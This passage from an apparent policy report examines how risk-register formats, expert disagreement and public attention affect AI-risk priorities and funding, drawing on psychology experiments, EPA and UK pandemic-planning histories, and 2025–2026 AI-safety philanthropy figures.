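Numerical estimates can be worth producing even if nobody fully trusts them. Barrett and colleagues tried to put a probability on the claim that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. In one small part of the argument, with seven components, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, and they doubted that anyone could justify figures that high. But they found that working through the estimates improved the argument, because it made people look for its weak points. They also suggest prioritizing doubts by how much each one matters and how hard it would be to resolve. A compiler with several cruxes and a small research budget could prioritize them in the same way.

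Many readers will still see only the summary page. Its row for B could show "0.1% to 20%; half the panel ranks it below fraud; trial due June 2027", with the dots beside it.

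## Does the format change which risks get attention and money?

No one seems to have published an experiment comparing which AI risks people worry about or fund when they see the same risks in different register formats. Without one, we have to look separately at whether format changes how readers judge a risk, whether their judgement changes how much public attention the risk gets, and whether that attention changes budgets. Psychologists have run good experiments on how readers react to disagreement. There is less evidence on attention, and the histories of two government rankings suggest that a high rank often brings in less money than the people who made the ranking hoped.

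### How do readers react when experts disagree?

Psychologists call it "ambiguity" when experts agree on a range, such as 10% to 30%, and "conflict" when one says 10% and another says 30%. In *Conflict aversion*, Smithson (1999) found across three studies that people generally prefer ambiguity to conflict and consider conflicting sources less credible. He suggests this is because disagreement makes people wonder whether the sources are trustworthy and forces them to disagree with at least one.

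When the outcome was bad, people split almost evenly between ambiguity and conflict. They preferred conflict if the bad outcome was very likely, perhaps because one expert offered some hope. Risk registers deal with bad outcomes, so their readers may not mind opposing figures much. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad.

*Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* (Smithson, Priest and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment in which 470 North American adults imagined running an art gallery. Pairs of experts had checked collections of 20 artworks for forgeries. One pair might agree that 10 were genuine, another might agree on "between 8 and 12", and in a third, one expert might say 8 and the other 12. Participants chose which pair to hire again. In half the tasks they saw only these summaries, and in the other half they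 saw the verdict on every artwork.

| Choice | Summary only | Every artwork listed |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed number over agreed range | 84% | 85% |
| Agreed number over conflicting numbers | 82% | 82% |
| Agreed range over conflicting numbers | 65% | 57% |

Participants' preference for the agreed range shrank when they could see which artworks the experts disagreed about. Splitting a dispute in a risk register into parts, such as capability, harmful tendency and opportunity for loss of control, might have a similar benefit. The effect was only eight percentage points, though, and the choices were hypothetical.

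The larger effect in the table is that more than four-fifths of choices favoured experts who agreed on one number. A pooled estimate is also one number, so readers who don't know how the compiler produced it may trust it as if the experts had really agreed.

Professionals react to disagreement too. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 people in the US insurance industry to price a year's cover against a flood, hurricane or house fire that would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modelling firms either agreed on a 1% chance, agreed on a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. Compared with the agreed 1%, average premiums were 25% higher for the range and 30% higher for the conflict. The difference between range and conflict was not statistically significant overall. Insurers charged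 8.3% less for the conflict than for the range when covering fire, 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes, but only the fire difference was significant.

Some of the increase in premiums may come from averaging rather than caution. The mean of 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, so an insurer who took the mean would charge 25% more than for an agreed 1%. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this, but their manuscript gives the expected loss at the mean as $1,125 instead of $1,250, which makes the check too lenient. Median premiums rose by 50% or more, so averaging probably can't explain all of the increase.

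The insurers' opinions of the modelling firms may be more useful to someone compiling a register. When the firms disagreed about fire, 44% of insurers thought at least one firm had done poor work, compared with 15% when the firms agreed. For floods and hurricanes, the differences were not statistically significant. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they may expect competent firms to agree. If readers of an AI register think the same way, they will forgive disagreement about loss of control more easily than disagreement about fraud.

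Layout can also matter. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment in which participants treated conflict and ambiguity alike when they compared either one with a small certain payment. When they chose directly between a conflicting lottery and an equivalent ambiguous one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflict. In *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions*, Dan, Sanghvi and Levy (2023) used a certain $5 and prizes of up to $120, with chances such as "25% to 75%" or "25% according to one source, 75% according to the other".

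If a register gives a range for cyberattacks and two opposing figures for loss of control, readers comparing the two may trust the second entry less because of its format. The compiler can avoid this by using the same format for every entry.

None of these experiments shows whether readers who distrust a disputed entry would spend more on it, as the insurers' higher prices suggest, or ignore it. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could show each official the same ten estimates for a biological attack in one of six formats, then ask them to divide $100 million between that risk and fraud. If answers typically fell about $25 million from the average, detecting a $10 million difference between two formats would take 100 people per format, using the standard rule of thumb 16 × (25/10)². Detecting a $5 million difference would take 400 per format.

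### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

The best evidence on this comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

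The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | Earlier experiment | Final experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12* |
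| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* | +0.11* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* | +0.07* |

Only the −0.42 result looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance and did not appear again in the larger final experiment. Participants also continued to rate immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. They don't settle the wider dispute, because a participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, while a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose among them. The study also varied news headlines rather than register formats, so it can't show what effect a register's format has. A stronger test would make people divide a fixed amount of time or money between the risks.

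Some campaigners have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction doesn't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. The barriers they identify include people's reluctance to think about death and difficulty grasping exponential growth. They published this in November 2025, and ten months later a warning about extinction reached far more people than any before it.

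### What set off the surge of attention in September 2026?

The surge followed statements by people inside AI companies, not the publication of a risk register. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the warning drew 142 million views on X alone. The head of Anthropic's alignment science team publicly agreed that AI could kill humanity, and put the chance within a decade above 10%. Senators from both parties responded within two days. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a warning about "serious" risks, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI issued their own.

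Similar warnings had attracted much less attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation announcement at Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Coxon's post had about 23 times as many views as Leike's, although Leike was far more senior, and the wording can't explain much of that difference.

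Lichtenberg suggests that growing opposition to data centres had made the public more receptive. He also discusses "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence about the likelihood of extinction, and a compiler shouldn't raise an estimate because of it.

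Polls after the surge suggest that people can worry about several kinds of AI risk at once. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Concern also seems to depend on politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same three years of AI progress, so a better-designed table in a risk register probably wouldn't have made their levels of concern more similar.

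### Which risks get too little attention?

Critics of existential-risk warnings think they draw attention away from present harms. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype about existential risk is disproportionate to its likelihood. Tucker and colleagues make a related complaint about the UN Panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk. The sensible part of this argument is that legislators have limited time and reporters have limited space, even if people's capacity for concern isn't limited.

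Others think the usual ways of assessing risk give catastrophes too little attention. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the *Nature* editorial and argues that a large enough possible harm deserves serious attention even on fairly weak evidence. Suppose a $5 million research programme would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth. The programme is worth the money if the disaster's probability is above 0.005%. A committee that considered only risks with a probability of at least 1% would reject the programme even if the true probability were 0.5%, a hundred times the break-even point.

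A low bar is also a problem, because people can imagine an almost unlimited number of trillion-dollar disasters. If a thousand passed, the programmes would cost $5 billion. It seems reasonable to let weak evidence justify a cheap investigation, but to require stronger evidence before spending large sums.

The choice of average can have a similar effect to an evidence threshold. In the invented example of AI-enabled fraud and a biological attack, suppose the government split $100 million between the two risks in proportion to their expected losses. The biological attack would get $86 million if the register used the mean, $70 million if it used the median and $56 million if it used the geometric mean of odds. If the government funded only risks with strong evidence, the attack would get nothing. This way of splitting money ignores what the money can achieve, but it shows how a technical choice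 could move funds without public debate.

Both complaints can be true. Catastrophic AI risks can dominate the news for a month while the official matrix has no entry for them, and discrimination can be missing from both the news and the matrix. Changing a register's format could fix the missing entries, but it would have little effect on what reporters cover.

### A ranking that didn't move the money

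In the 1980s, Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), asked 75 of the agency's professionals to compare 31 environmental problems by their cancer risks, other health risks, ecological damage and effects on welfare, such as poor visibility. In the resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), the staff concluded that EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks", according to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*. They considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites relatively low ones, while polls showed that the public ranked them the other way round.

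The ranking did not quickly change public opinion. Nor did it quickly change EPA's spending, partly because Congress had already decided much of the budget. In October 1986, a few months before the report came out, Congress had authorised $8.5 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites. EPA's managers couldn't move that money to indoor air, even though their staff thought it more dangerous. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, lists the obstacles to setting priorities objectively: detailed instructions in law, political and public pressure, the agency's own bureaucratic habits, and poor data, which is the only one a better table would have helped with.

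Interest in ranking risks continued anyway. Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the EPA Science Advisory Board to review the ranking, and it set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts. Their 1990 report, *Reducing Risk*, examined how to reduce the largest risks as well as how to compare them. Some decision-makers then proposed "risk based budgeting", which would put money into the worst risks first. In *Not by Risk Alone*, Shifrin describes this as an attempt to put budget arguments into scientific terms. EPA still called *Unfinished Business* "groundbreaking" in later Senate testimony.

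The ranking therefore seems to have changed how officials talked more than how they spent money, at least at first. That isn't necessarily a failure, because Congress may have valued things the staff didn't count, such as fairness to people who live near a waste site, and a large risk can be hard for an agency to reduce. EPA, for example, can't easily change the air inside millions of private homes. Still, the case is discouraging for anyone who expects a new AI ranking to redirect public money within a year or two.

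### A high-ranked risk and the wrong preparations

UK officials did act on the ranking of pandemic influenza. Before 2020 the national register listed it among the country's most serious risks, and the government wrote a strategy for it and stockpiled antiviral drugs. But the pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus.

Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, said in a statement on its *Module 1 Report*, "The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic." Planners had written about flu for years, but their preparations were inadequate for the pandemic that struck. Hallett also found "fatal strategic flaws" in how the country assessed its risks. Health and social care were already running close to or beyond capacity in normal times, so pandemic flu's years near the top of the register had not created much spare capacity.

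The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) attributes part of the problem to how officials handled expert advice. Advisers did not have enough freedom to express differing views, and groupthink often weakened their advice. The inquiry also criticised the reliance on single worst-case scenarios and recommended assessing a wider range. The pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about flu. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, lists this outdated strategy and the flawed approach to risk assessment among the inquiry's main findings.

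This is probably the best real example of a register's format affecting preparations. One detailed scenario got a high score, and planners prepared for it. If the entry had described a severe respiratory pandemic of unknown type, with flu as one example, planners might have thought more about testing, contact tracing and protective equipment, which would have been useful against either virus. But this is only one case, and officials might have concentrated on flu even with a better register, because it had killed millions in 1918.

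Pandemic flu's high rank also did not stop officials from pausing some of their preparations for it to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. Unlike a pandemic, a no-deal exit had a set date and a minister who asked about it every week.

### How much do funders spend on AI risks?

The most detailed recent count of philanthropic money is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November. Manifund, a platform for small grants, is itself one of the funders listed, and many of the figures are estimates.

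| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| All 13 funders in the table | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

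The totals in the last row are simple sums, so they double-count money that one funder gives through another. They also mix money for different purposes. The $409 million for Coefficient Giving combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2025, and its public database leaves out some large grants. The $1 billion for 2026 is for catastrophic risks in general, so some may go to risks other than AI. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it hadn't published a list. Its programme covers AI's effects on young people as well as biological and cyber risks, so this "AI safety" total includes money for some near-term harms.

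No comparable total seems to exist for near-term AI risks, and one would be hard to produce. When a bank pays for software that detects deepfakes, the cost goes into its fraud budget. An employer that tests a hiring tool for bias may record the cost as legal compliance. Anyone who claims that catastrophic risks get more or less money than near-term ones would have to count this spending first. Government spending is also hard to separate. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, but that sum includes money from charities and AI companies, and nobody has published a breakdown.

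People who work on bias and people who work on extinction may compete for the same grants, but funding for both kinds of safety work is small compared with AI investment. The Clark Center's *AI Risks* (2026) puts this year's investment by the largest cloud companies at about $800 billion, over 400 times the total in the table.

Public attention doesn't explain most of the growth in funding. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, published two months before the surge, already forecast that Coefficient would more than double its giving and Macroscopic would more than triple its own. It also reported that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly convinced donors. Coefficient did launch a call for founders of new AI safety organisations on 9 September, the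 day after Coxon resigned, but it almost certainly began designing the programme before the resignation.

More philanthropic money may become available. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate of about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, which could support $37–100 billion of spending a year across all causes. Chuzeville models how much would reach AI safety after accounting for assets that donors can't easily sell, how quickly donors give and which causes they choose. A register could plausibly influence the choice of cause, particularly for new donors who haven't settled on their priorities.

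### Does anyone cite a register when choosing what to fund?

The bulletin's profiles of the largest funders don't mention a risk register. Coefficient usually finds grants through its own research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on part-time recommenders and on the priorities of its donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include liability laws and off-switches for AI. Someone at these organisations may well consult a register, but the organisations don't give it as the reason for a grant.

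The Survival and Flourishing Fund has to handle disagreement, but its recommenders disagree about grants rather than probabilities. It attributes $10.4 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender". This is presumably an average of the human recommenders, so the choice between an average and individual judgements affects how the fund allocates money. The fund also asked a panel of nine outside organisations for positive, negative or abstaining opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits were in dispute, though the panel cannot approve or veto grants. A register could do something similar for disputed risks.

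Governments have a stronger reason to use registers because they write them. The UK's flu strategy is a clear case of planning that followed a ranked risk. The EU's Code of Practice connects a list to spending more directly. The list's format is very plain, but signing the Code creates a commitment that can require a company to pay for tests. EPA's much more careful ranking never created such a commitment.
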